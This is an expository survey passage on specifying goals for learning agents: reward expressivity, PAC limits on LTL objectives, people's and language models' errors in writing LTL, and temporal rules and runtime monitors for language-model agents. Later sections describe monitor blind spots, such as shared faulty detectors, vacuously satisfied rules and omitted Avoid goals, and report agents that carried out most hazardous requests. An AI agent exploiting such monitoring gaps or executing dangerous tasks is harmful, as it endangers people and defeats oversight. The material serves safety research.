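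Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, keeps the yes-or-no verdict for each case but requires a "yes" in at least a specified percentage of cases. Experts estimate how likely obstacles such as a broken sensor are, and the method calculates how often the high-level goals will hold. Analysts select countermeasures where this rate falls below the required one. Industrial users of KAOS had lacked such a method for goals that contained percentages.

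Probabilistic and fuzzy goals can rank the same systems differently. Suppose deliveries are due within three minutes. One robot is always ten seconds late, while another is on time in 95% of cases and an hour late in the rest. Only the second robot meets a probabilistic goal of 95% on-time delivery. A fuzzy goal could rank the first robot higher by giving each of its deliveries a score of 0.98, while the second robot averages 0.95 because its on-time deliveries score 1 and its late ones score 0.

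A fuzzy score can serve directly as a learner's reward, and speed is natural to score this way. A required percentage works better as a constraint on the satisfaction probability, because a learner that only adds up scores could make up for too many failures on one goal with very good results on another.

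## What scalar reward can express and what temporal objectives can be learned

Training a learner on rewards presupposes that some reward captures the goal. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004, one always does, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, the reward. David Silver and colleagues made the related claim in 2021 that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy proposed, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

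The hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is for the learner to take one particular action in each state. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other expresses this goal. But an engineer who already knows the right action in every state doesn't need a learner. A more interesting version of the hypothesis starts from what people want to happen and leaves the learner to work out how to achieve it.

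### When a goal is equivalent to a reward

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking, by preference, of finite histories and gambles between them. They prove that a reward can reproduce this ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The ranking compares any two gambles, though it may rate them as equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
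| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. |

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function u whose expected value gives the ranking. An engineer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to u, but this reward might depend on everything that happened before. Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence. It makes the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h equal to

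u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

so the reward r(t) depends only on the step itself. Such a reward is called a Markov reward. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, which lets the theorem cover tasks that end as well as discounted and average rewards.

A single Achieve goal, ◊delivered, meets all five conditions if u is 1 for histories that contain a delivery and 0 for the rest. A delivery step has r = 1, and it has γ = 0 because later steps cannot change u. Every other step has r = 0 and γ = 1. A single Avoid goal works the same way, with a reward of −1 for the violation.

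Repeated response fails the last condition. Suppose u is −1 if an order is still waiting at the end of a history and 0 otherwise. A history with one idle step and a history with one delivery then both have utility 0. Adding an order at the start of each changes the idle history's utility to −1 but leaves the delivery history's at 0. The equation can't produce both results, since r(t) + γ(t) × 0 is a single number. Adding a memory of whether an order is waiting to each step fixes this, because a reward of −1 when an order starts to wait and +1 when a delivery clears it then gives the right total.

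Even then, the total covers only a finite history, and no finite history is enough to determine whether order ⇒ ◊delivered holds. The theorem therefore applies more directly to goals with deadlines than to unbounded ones.

Limits on probabilities violate independence. Suppose the warehouse robot again has a limit of 1% on trips that enter an occupied aisle. The short route's 5% risk exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the long route. Now suppose the robot must take the long route on nine trips out of ten, and the owner chooses only the route for the tenth. The short route is faster and now brings the overall risk to only 0.5%, so the owner prefers it. The preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same alternative, the long route.

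Strict priorities violate continuity. If staying out of occupied aisles always comes before delivering, the owner ranks a safe delivery above staying in the dock, and staying in the dock above entering an occupied aisle. No gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is exactly as good as staying in the dock. Any chance of a violation makes the gamble worse than staying in the dock, and without that chance the gamble is a safe delivery, which is better.

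Bowling and colleagues discuss constrained objectives like the 1% limit and conclude that these don't always fit their notion of a goal. That is consistent, but in ordinary usage the warehouse owner's 1% limit is a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis also means giving up goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, such as a goal that involves both justice and mercy with no rate of exchange between them. The theorem is best read as a list of the assumptions a designer makes by writing down a reward.

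### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in terms of the learner's behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of fixed-length trajectories. A reward captures the first kind of task if exactly the acceptable policies are optimal. For each definition, the paper shows that no Markov reward can capture some tasks.

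Their main counterexample has two states with two actions each. A robot keeps moving between two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Its task is to turn left at one junction and right at the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then turning left and turning right must both lead to the highest possible value at each junction. Turning left at both junctions is therefore optimal too, although the task forbids it.

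A reward based only on the robot's position also fails to express "always move in the same direction", for a similar reason. On a grid, this task has four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no such reward makes just these four optimal. Temporal logic can easily express the task as four "always" formulas joined by "or". A reward could also express it if the state included the direction of the previous move. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues later resolved the two-junction example by constructing a richer state. These counterexamples therefore count against rewards without memory, but leave open whether some reward with memory would work.

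Another counterexample is weaker. It assumes a preference for one policy over another based on what each would do in a state that neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues seem right to reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about what happens can't distinguish them.

Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each set. Nearly every setting they tried contained sets that no reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different. The test is efficient. It calculates how often each policy is expected to visit each state, turns the task into linear inequalities between policy values, and either returns a reward or proves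 that none exists.

Whether a scalar reward can express a task can also depend on where the learner will work. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An engineer may therefore be unable to write the reward before knowing which warehouse the learner will work in.

### Rankings, risk and keeping options open

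Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right policy optimal. A learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should still push it towards the better policies among those it does find.

By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only by adding them with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out the following ways to combine them.

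| Rule | How it ranks policies for the robot |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | by safety, and by deliveries only where safety is equal |
| Worst case | by whichever of safety and deliveries scores lower |
| Thresholds | by how many objectives reach a required level |
| Constraint | by deliveries among policies that are safe enough |

With a large enough penalty for entering an occupied aisle, the robot chooses the long route. The penalty still doesn't reproduce a lexicographic ranking, because among the remaining policies enough extra deliveries can outweigh a small extra risk. Whether this matters depends on how close training gets to the optimum. An engineer who can compute the best policy exactly doesn't need the penalty to reproduce the whole ranking.

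Skalse and Abate also consider aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a curved utility function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no change to the reward at each step can make its sum equal this curved function of the old sum, if the new reward has to work for every conceivable behaviour and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under these conditions, the total can only be scaled and shifted by a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the learner has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that amount.

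The third class consists of modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the dock", which concern what the learner could do as well as what it does. A robot that never returns can still satisfy this task, and one that loses the ability to return may show no visible fault. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly, because the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

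LTL has this limitation too. As Skalse and Abate note, it describes only what occurs along a behaviour, so it has no operator for "able to". An analyst can write the Maintain goal □returnable, but someone still has to determine which states make "returnable" true. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express many modal statements directly because they refer to the different futures possible from a state.

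### Where LTL stands among the alternatives

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms for stating an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider policies that may choose actions at random but have no memory. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it.

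Each of five formalisms can express a task that the other four cannot: LTL, reward machines, long-run average reward, reward with an added term for the policy's own randomness, and a function applied to the expected total reward. Some formalisms can express everything that those below them in expressiveness can, and the most expressive is a direct ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these more expressive formalisms in general.

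Discounted reward can express rankings that an LTL formula cannot. Suppose a robot can choose between three endless jobs, worth 0, 1 and 2 to its owner. A reward can rank all three, but an LTL formula is either true or false of each job, so at least two of them tie. Optimize goals usually need this kind of ranking.

A discounted reward can't express a goal that requires eventual delivery but places no value on speed. Suppose the robot delivers at each step with probability q, set by its policy. Under ◊delivered, the satisfaction probability is 1 for every q above 0 and 0 at q = 0. The expected discounted total is continuous in q, so if it is the same for every q above 0, it must have the same value at q = 0, when the robot never delivers.

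*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. The apparent conflict with Subramani and colleagues arises because the two works compare different things. A reward machine that only recognises finite patterns can't determine whether something happens infinitely often, but one used to rank policies can assign different amounts of reward to different patterns, which a true-or-false formula can't do.

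### What finite experience can guarantee

An objective that captures the goal exactly may still be impossible to learn reliably. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies this using a standard criterion called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After N sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose probability of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible. N may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

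They prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm for all environments if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which its truth is always settled, whatever happens later. In Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy, these are the formulas that are both safety and guarantee properties.

The proof centers on two warehouse environments. In each, a robot stands in front of two levers, and each pull does nothing with probability 1 − p. In the first warehouse, pulling the left lever eventually lets the robot deliver, while pulling the right lever eventually traps it permanently in a broken state. In the second, the levers are swapped. The best policy in either warehouse is to keep pulling the correct lever, which leads to a delivery with probability 1.

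Until some lever has worked, the two warehouses look identical to the learner. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two warehouses also add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. A learner that has seen nothing happen can only guess, and in at least one of the warehouses it is wrong at least half the time. After N pulls, nothing has happened with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the failure rate can stay below δ only if

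½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this comes to 1,609 pulls for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. For any N the algorithm's designer chooses, some smaller p makes that N insufficient.

The result applies both to reaching the delivery state (◊T) and to never reaching the broken one (□¬T), since the robot in these warehouses eventually ends up in one or the other. Yang and colleagues relabel the states to cover every other formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a loop that the system can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. They let the robot wait in that loop, so that the levers determine the verdict.

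A deadline helps only if it settles the whole formula.

| Goal | States needed to settle it | PAC guarantee in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| ◊delivered | no fixed number | no |
| □¬aisle | no fixed number | no |
| order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered | no fixed number | no |
| ◊≤3 delivered | 4 | yes |
| order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered, for orders at the first 1,000 positions | 1,003 | yes |

The goal order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered is a safety property, but it isn't finitary. A new order could always arrive and go undelivered, so no fixed number of steps can establish that the goal holds. Limiting the goal to one shift makes it finitary.

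A fixed number of steps makes PAC learning possible because it makes rare events unimportant. If a lever works with probability 0.000001 per pull, the probability that it works within 1,003 pulls is about 0.001, so a learner that has never seen it work can choose wrongly and lose very little. Without a time limit, the lever eventually works with probability 1, and the same mistake loses everything. Discounting has a similar effect to a fixed number of steps because it gives the distant future almost no weight, and PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

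Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues, on the lever environment with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to find a nearly optimal policy nine times out of ten. The theorem implies that no number of training steps is certain to be enough in an unfamiliar environment, even with a simulator that lets the learner sample any action in any state. It doesn't imply that these algorithms usually fail, and Hahn and colleagues' tests on 21 models went well.

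Rajeev Alur and colleagues reached a related result at about the same time, in a 2021 framework for transforming specifications in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues describe its theorem as a weaker version of their own.

### Ways around the theorem

If the engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, 1,609 pulls are enough for δ = 0.1 in the lever problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee from such a bound, and one by Fu and Topcu that instead requires as input how long the environment takes to settle down. The designer of a simulated grid can easily supply a bound on the probabilities because they chose them, but nobody knows the probability of the rarest event that matters in a warehouse with people in it.

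An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a particular quality in advance. Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method runs for a set time, then returns a policy and an error bound ε. However, the returned ε can be 1, which gives no information about the policy's quality.

Other researchers change the meaning of the formula. In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues (2017), each temporal operator expires after a random time, so "never enter the aisle" means "don't enter the aisle before the operator expires". If the chance of expiry is 0.001 per step, a robot that first enters the aisle after 5,000 steps has only a 0.7% chance of violating the goal. This in effect adds a soft deadline, and the engineer should ask whether a violation after 5,000 steps really matters that much less than an immediate one.

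*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a general condition for learnability in its title. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough beginning of a behaviour determines the objective's value to any desired precision. Discounted totals are continuous, but the satisfaction of ◊T is not, because a single late event can change its value from 0 to 1.

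Hahn and colleagues' reward scheme also replaces the formula with a modified objective, which depends on a parameter ζ. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this objective is PAC-learnable for any fixed ζ, but the engineer still has to choose ζ without knowing the transition probabilities.

Average rewards do not need the parameter. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that some formulas have no memoryless long-run average reward whose optimal policies are all optimal for the formula. Suppose one route passes the delivery point, another bypasses it, and both end in the same endless loop. The long-run average depends only on the loop, so both routes score the same, although only one satisfies ◊delivered. A reward machine solves this by recording whether the robot has delivered and giving a reward of 1 per step from then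 on. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine always exists.

It also proves that a learner can find an optimal policy for any LTL formula as the number of samples grows without bound. This is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because, although the learner's policy eventually becomes good, the engineer can never calculate from the number of samples alone that it already has. That may be acceptable for a robot in a game. For an Avoid goal about people in an aisle, a finitary goal that guarantees less is probably more useful, because the engineer can find out whether the policy meets it.

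### Whether an Achieve goal lets an agent stop

A learner trained on the Achieve goal ◊T maximises the probability of satisfying it, so the goal may not give the learner a natural place to stop, just as a reward that can always be increased does not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Because the system can never be completely certain that it has made them, it always has some reason to count again or make more.

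The problem arises when the robot is unsure whether it has delivered. If it knows that it has, ◊delivered is true whatever it does next, and it gains nothing by continuing. But if it is only 99% sure, a second consignment that arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the first, raises the probability of ◊delivered to 99.9%, and a third like it raises it to 99.99%. If only this probability counts, the robot always gains something by sending another consignment.

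A deadline limits this. Once the hour is over, the robot can't change whether the goods arrived in time, so it has no reason to send more, even if it doesn't know whether they did. Before the deadline, it still has a reason to send as many consignments as it can. An Avoid goal with no time limit has no such end, so a maximiser may keep adding precautions indefinitely.

A more direct reply is to require a threshold instead of a maximum, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If 98% is enough, the robot that is 99% sure has nothing left to do. Skalse and Abate's threshold rule gives a policy at 98% and a policy at 99.99% the same rank. They show that no Markov reward can reproduce this rule if some policies reach the threshold and others don't. An engineer who wants satisficing therefore has to change what training optimises rather than adjust the reward.

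Thresholds are also easier to test, at least for finitary goals. If the delivery arrives within the hour in all 299 independent trials, the engineer can reject any success rate below 99% with 95% confidence. For an unbounded goal, a trial without a delivery never counts as a failure, because the delivery could still arrive later.

But a threshold only permits the robot to stop. A policy that sends one consignment and a policy that sends a thousand rank equally if both exceed 98%, and nothing in the objective prevents training from producing the second. To make the robot prefer stopping, the engineer has to rank the policies above the threshold, for instance by how little energy and stock they use. The constraint rule in Skalse and Abate has this form. Under it, the robot looks for the plan that uses the fewest resources among those that are good enough, which usually means sending one consignment.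 It is still optimising, though, and to save resources it will sacrifice anything the engineer left out of the ranking, such as the condition of the floor or the patience of the staff.

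## Errors in writing temporal objectives, for people and language models

If a temporal formula doesn't say what its author meant, monitors, model checkers and training methods that use it will check or produce the wrong behaviour without warning. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying such errors after two of them attended a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

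### How people misread and miswrite formulas

Greenman and colleagues first had 90 students in an applied logic course write questions about LTL and answer each other's. They then gave the questions that produced the most revealing mistakes to 57 more students, to 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and to 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given behaviour satisfied a formula. The questions involved very simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

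In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues added five surveys with over 3,000 responses. Three of the surveys also covered LTLf, the version of LTL for behaviours that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
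| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course about LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 24 participants in a survey at an LTLf research symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between surveys, and the symposium survey was meant to take 15 minutes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them.

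The most common writing error was omitting "always", which the 57 students did in 47 of the 285 formulas they wrote. For example, someone who makes this error writes "whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state" as red → ○¬red, which applies the rule only at the first state.

The students had the most trouble reading "until". About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, thought that x U y could be true even if y never happened, which is what "unless" (W) means. Fewer thought that x had to stop when y began.

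People also overlooked earlier states. Asked to state that the red light is on in exactly one state, many wrote ◊(red ∧ ○□¬red). This formula only requires a last red state, so the light could have been on in earlier states too. Eight answers in the symposium survey contained this mistake. A correct version is ◊red ∧ □(red ⇒ ○□¬red), which requires the light to be on at some point and never again after that.

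Other errors were about exactly which step a formula refers to. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", beginners wrote □¬○○○red in 11 answers, apparently because they thought ○○○red referred to several states in a row. The formula bans the red light from position 3 onwards.

Some students added operators that sounded right in English, as in (□red) U ¬red for "red is always on until it is off". This formula doesn't express what the students meant. Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until" it is true if the light is off at the start.

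### Which errors a KAOS keyword prevents

Neither study tested KAOS, but its patterns suggest that an analyst could avoid some of these errors by choosing a keyword and filling in the conditions.

| Error | Robot example | Does the keyword help? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten outer "always" | order → ◊delivered | Yes. Every pattern has the thick arrow, which contains an "always". |
| Forgotten inner "always" | low ⇒ docked, when the robot should stay docked for good | No. Both versions are Maintain goals. |
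| "Until" read as "unless" | low ⇒ docked U charged, with no promise that the charger works | Yes. Maintain uses W. |
| First condition expected to stop | docked W charged, read as "leave once charged" | No. W lets the robot stay. |
| Wrong step | staff ⇒ ¬aisle instead of staff ⇒ ○¬aisle | No. The analyst has to choose the step. |
| Earlier events overlooked | "deliver exactly once" as ◊(delivered ∧ ○□¬delivered) | No. This takes an Achieve goal and an Avoid goal. |
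| Extra operator | (□docked) U charged | Mostly. The pattern already has its operators in place. |

So the keywords deal with the commonest writing error and the commonest reading error, but not with errors about exact timing or counting.

English keywords can also cause mistakes. In one course that used the modelling language Electrum, where the "next" operator was called "after", some students wrote "red after not red", as in ordinary English. The software silently inserted an "and" before "after" and accepted a formula with a different meaning. The maintainers of the related Alloy language agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line, and the course renamed the operator "next_state". "Achieve" carries a similar risk, since a client may expect an achieved condition to last.

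### Language models as translators

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), over 90% of the LTL formulas that language models generate are syntactically valid. However, the survey found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended subject matter. It also describes how a model checker given a formula with the wrong meaning can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

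Measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a system built on GPT-4o scored between 94.5% and 96.7% on three older benchmarks. These figures are the share of formulas that match the reference answer symbol for symbol. Exact matching is workable there because the benchmark formulas are short and regular. On freer text, it would reject ¬◊aisle when the reference answer is □¬aisle, although the two mean the same.

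A better test is to look for a behaviour that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none exists in either direction, the formulas are equivalent. If one exists in only one direction, the formula it satisfies is more permissive. For example, every behaviour that satisfies order ⇒ ◊delivered also satisfies order → ◊delivered, but the reverse is not true, so the formula with the thin arrow is too permissive.

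Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the NuSMV model checker for both tests in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. The comparison only works if both formulas use the same propositions, so they gave the language models a fixed list that linked phrases to propositions. The test material included textbook exercises and examples from *Little Tricky Logic*. The models did better on syntax than on meaning. Detailed prompts generally helped, and having the model build the formula by completing Python code helped substantially. On 56 security requirements without a fixed list of propositions, the main source of error was still the scope of temporal operators.

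Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements from real specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the results were judged by hand. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 mini 63%, with the other four in between. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone must then identify the correct one.

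About a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong, some for several reasons. Newcomb and Ochoa list nine types of error, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 2 | invalid notation |
| Operators | 24 | a missing temporal operator, or a misused operator |
| Logic of the requirement | 62 | omitted parts, unintended implications, or formulas that can be true despite a violation |
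| Propositions | 49 | badly formulated, negatively worded or unused propositions |

The hardest requirement, which only 17% of attempts got right, was to allow manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula required override to be permitted when neither condition held, but was vacuously true when either did, so it did not forbid override in those cases. It lacked an Avoid goal stating that override is not permitted under either condition. Choosing the Avoid keyword would have made the writer state this prohibition.

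The hand-checking may have been too lenient. One formula counted as correct has the form (f ∨ ¬a) → ○e, with no outer "always". Taken literally, it constrains only the start of a behaviour. Unless the original requirement was only about the start, the formula contains the error that students make most often.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), translation success fell as the formula's temporal operators became more deeply nested and as its automaton grew. The length of the English text predicted success less consistently.

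Newer models aren't always better either. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models translate safety rules for household robots into formulas, then used automata to test the formulas for equivalence. GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. All three made syntax errors in at most 0.1% of cases.

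Four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, correctly translated 95% to 99% of the rules about order, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off", but only 37% to 79% of the rules against unsafe states. The lower scores are surprising because rules against unsafe states are mostly plain Avoid goals. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to prohibitions that apply only under a condition, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the rules about order have conditions too.

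The English wording may contribute to these errors. One rule reads, in essence, "when the stove is on, do not place it next to anything flammable". The reference formula forbids the stove from being next to anything flammable while it is on. A robot that switches on a stove with paper already beside it violates the formula, although it hasn't placed anything. If a model took "place" literally, its translation would be defensible but still marked wrong.

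### Helping people and models get the formula right

Small models write LTL more accurately when software permits only valid syntax and supplies similar examples. In *LTLGuard* (2026), this help raised the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo from 51% to 93% valid syntax and from 31% to 67% correct meaning. About a quarter of the formulas it wrote with this help were therefore valid LTL with the wrong meaning.

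*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that relies on a person to choose between candidate formulas. It shows the person a short behaviour that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the person accepts or rejects it. If each answer eliminates half of the candidates, four answers are enough to choose from 16. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, the method was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier ones and reduced the work of checking by a factor of up to 10.83.

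This division of labour suits people because they judge behaviours more accurately than they write formulas. In the surveys that included LTLf, the students and symposium participants misjudged a given behaviour in 2% to 8% of answers, but made errors in 21% to 34% of answers when writing a formula.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as calling software tools or moving a robot. Developers can put temporal rules in its instructions, check its plan before it acts, or block individual actions while it runs.

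Zhan and colleagues use two groups of rules. "State invariants" forbid a condition, either always or under some trigger, so most are Avoid goals. "Ordering constraints" include Cease goals, such as turning off an appliance, rules about the next state, and rules with "until". Plans are finite, so a plan that ends with the stove on breaks the rule that the stove must eventually be off.

One of their rules mistranslates "until". In English, the rule requires an unplugged appliance to be off until someone plugs it in again. The formula uses U, which also requires that someone eventually plug it in, so a robot that unplugs a toaster and puts it away for good violates the rule. W doesn't add that requirement and would match the English better. Four experts had produced the library and checked its syntax with software, but a syntax check can't find this kind of mistake.

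Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of the rules by having models plan household tasks in a simulator with no safety rules, with rules in English, and with the same rules in LTL. Software checked every plan against the formulas. In each cell below, the first number is the share of plans rated safe and the second is the share that reached the goal.

| Model | No rules | English rules | LTL rules |
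|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% / 62.4% | 71.8% / 66.0% | 73.9% / 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% / 77.3% | 90.6% / 84.6% | 91.2% / 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% / 83.4% | 84.3% / 84.3% | 86.5% / 87.1% |

Adding LTL rules raised safety by 6 to 10 percentage points, and the models also completed more tasks. Most of the improvement came from stating the rules, since writing them in LTL rather than English added at most 2.2 points. Some of the improvement may have come from better-formed plans, because a small model that produced almost no usable plans scored 0% on safety.

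Safe plans don't guarantee safe execution. Claude Opus 4.7 had a safety rate of 92% for plans but only 55% when it controlled actions in a more detailed simulator. The tasks differed, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the detailed simulator also exposes hazards that a plan leaves out, such as carrying a phone too close to water. In the simulator test, the software merged several runs of each task into a tree and looked for violations on any branch, so it can find violations only in the runs it has sampled.

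The violations it finds are useful as feedback. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the exact violation and could revise up to three times, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 14.6 percentage points. With feedback from a language-model judge, it rose by 8.5 points. The judge had overlooked or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of unsafe runs.

Other systems intervene while the agent is running. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against rules such as "perform this check before that action" and "never send this data there". In KAOS terms, the first rule is an Avoid goal with a release condition. Because the record of calls so far is finite, VIGIL can turn each decision into a single query for a logic solver.

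The robot agent in *SafeMind* (2025) checks constraints just before each action, and it satisfied 84% of the temporal ones. Temporal constraints were the hardest kind for all the agents tested, partly because language models miscount steps and partly because plans are too coarse to specify exact timing.

Blocking an action can stop an agent from finishing its task, or it can help the agent finish. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which blocking forbidden actions raised the success rate, because those actions would have made the task impossible by corrupting data. A rule's effect on task success therefore depends on what the agent would have done without it and on whether the agent can find another route.

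### When the formula is right but the outcome is wrong

Even a correct formula gives the wrong result if the software misjudges when its propositions are true. For example, suppose an assistant must not book travel before someone approves the budget. If the software detects approval by searching messages for the word "approved", a message containing "not yet approved" will allow the assistant to book, and changing the temporal operators would not fix this.

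A monitor that uses the same faulty detector as the robot won't reveal the detector's errors. If the warehouse robot's camera misses a person in the aisle, a monitor that uses the same camera records no violation when the robot drives in. The violation rates in *SENTINEL* exclude this kind of error, because the simulator supplies the true state of every object.

Translation systems often neglect grounding, the step that connects propositions to things in the world. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) lists the lack of accurate grounding among the weaknesses of earlier systems. Models can also produce inconsistent propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa found separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". Unless someone adds the domain property that exactly one of them holds, the logic allows both to be true at once.

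An agent can also satisfy its rules vacuously by doing very little, so a safety rate is not very informative without the rate of completed tasks. Software such as *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) filters out contradictory and trivial formulas, but a sensible formula can still be vacuously true of a particular run. In the detailed simulator, the model Gemma 3 27B had the highest safety rate, 77%, and the lowest success rate, 31%. Only 16% of its runs were both safe and successful, compared with 52% for GPT-5.5, which had a lower safety rate.

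The remaining error is omitting an Avoid goal. People usually discover a missing Achieve goal quickly, because they notice that an expected result, such as a delivery, hasn't happened. A missing Avoid goal may go unnoticed until the agent does what everyone assumed it wouldn't. Even then, no monitor returns a "false" verdict, because it has no formula for that goal.

Without safety rules, between 68% and 82% of the plans were safe, which suggests that the three models can infer many hazards that nobody has mentioned, but far from all. Agents may also carry out a request that is itself dangerous. Zhan and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, an earlier benchmark on which the best agent refused only 5% of 450 hazardous tasks.

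A library of hazards helps with the Avoid goals that people tend to forget. In *SENTINEL*, two experts label types of object with properties such as "liquid" or "dangerous appliance", and software then generates the rules for whatever objects are in the room. A bottle of oil, for example, gets the rule that keeps liquids away from electronics. But an object without the right label gets no rule, so a forgotten label can still leave out an Avoid goal.

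An analyst can instead write one broad Avoid goal. For a software agent, the goal contact ⇒ authorised forbids contact with any system that isn't on an approved list, so the analyst has to identify the systems the agent needs but doesn't have to foresee every dangerous one. The goal also blocks harmless contacts until someone approves them, and it depends on reliably detecting each contact.
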